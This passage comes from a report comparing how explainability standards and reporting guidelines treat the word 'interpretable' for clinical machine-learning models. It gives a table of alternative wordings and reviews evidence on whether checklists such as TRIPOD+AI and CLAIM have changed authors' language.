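Suppose Ding and colleagues had written, "We built an interpretable boosted model using SHAP." The table shows how they might revise the sentence to suit each proposal. Several versions describe checks they would have to carry out first, and the Article 86 version is about a hypothetical lender's model instead of theirs.

| Proposal | Can "interpretable" stay? | Possible wording |
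|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Not as a claim about the model's structure | We built an opaque-box boosted model and used SHAP to give oncologists post hoc explanations, which we tested on them. |
| NIST framework | Yes, if users learn what the output means | We built a boosted model, described its workings with SHAP, and told oncologists what each risk score means for the next cycle. |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The Act doesn't award the label | The instructions tell doctors how to read the boosted model's risk score, when to rely on it, and what the SHAP plots leave out. |
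| AI Act, Article 86 | The Act doesn't award the label | Our employee refused your loan after seeing a computer-generated risk score, and your missed payments were the main reason. |
| TRIPOD+AI | It takes no position | We developed a boosted model on 691 patients, evaluated it on 296, and provide the full model for others to use. |
| CLAIM 2024, if the inputs were images | Yes, because it defines neither word | We explained the boosted model's results with SHAP, list our settings, and checked the explanations by altering the inputs. |
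| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, if the model passes their tests | We built an interpretable boosted model, whose leading SHAP inputs were clinically plausible and kept their order in 1,000 resamples. |
| Hall, Gill and Schmidt | Only with a different model | We built an interpretable additive model, and used SHAP, debugging and fairness tests to examine it. |
| Swain | No | We built a black-box boosted model and used SHAP to explain its predictions. |
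| Explanation card | It makes no claim about the whole model | For this patient and 50 similar ones, the SHAP plot roughly shows how the prediction changes with white cell count. |

Swain's version is the only one that Ding and colleagues could adopt just by changing a few words. It is also among the least informative, since readers learn what software the team ran but not whether the explanations were any good. The versions for CLAIM and the explanation card are more useful because each includes a check that could have failed.

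### Whether authors have changed what they write

Researchers have measured how fully papers follow some of these guidelines, but their measures don't capture the choice of label. For example, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a scoring system for comparing the completeness of reports across fields and over time. Since the checklist has no item on explanation, a paper could get full marks whether it called its model interpretable, explainable or neither.

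CLAIM scores come closer, because item 31 of the checklist covers explainability methods. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* scored 325 studies against the checklist and found that scores rose over the years. The guideline might have caused this, or reporting might have been improving anyway. In dentistry, *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* found that average compliance was 73.3%, but only one of the studies it reviewed reported an explainability method. The others may still have complied with item 31, because it applies only to authors who used such a method. Neither review compared the words that authors chose before and after the checklist appeared.

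These studies therefore provide no evidence that a standard has changed how authors use "interpretable". The applied papers suggest that authors can follow a guideline and still use the word in the old way. Luo and colleagues, for example, said they had followed TRIPOD and still called their random forest interpretable. The chemotherapy paper appeared six months after TS 6254, too soon to expect the standard to have had an effect.
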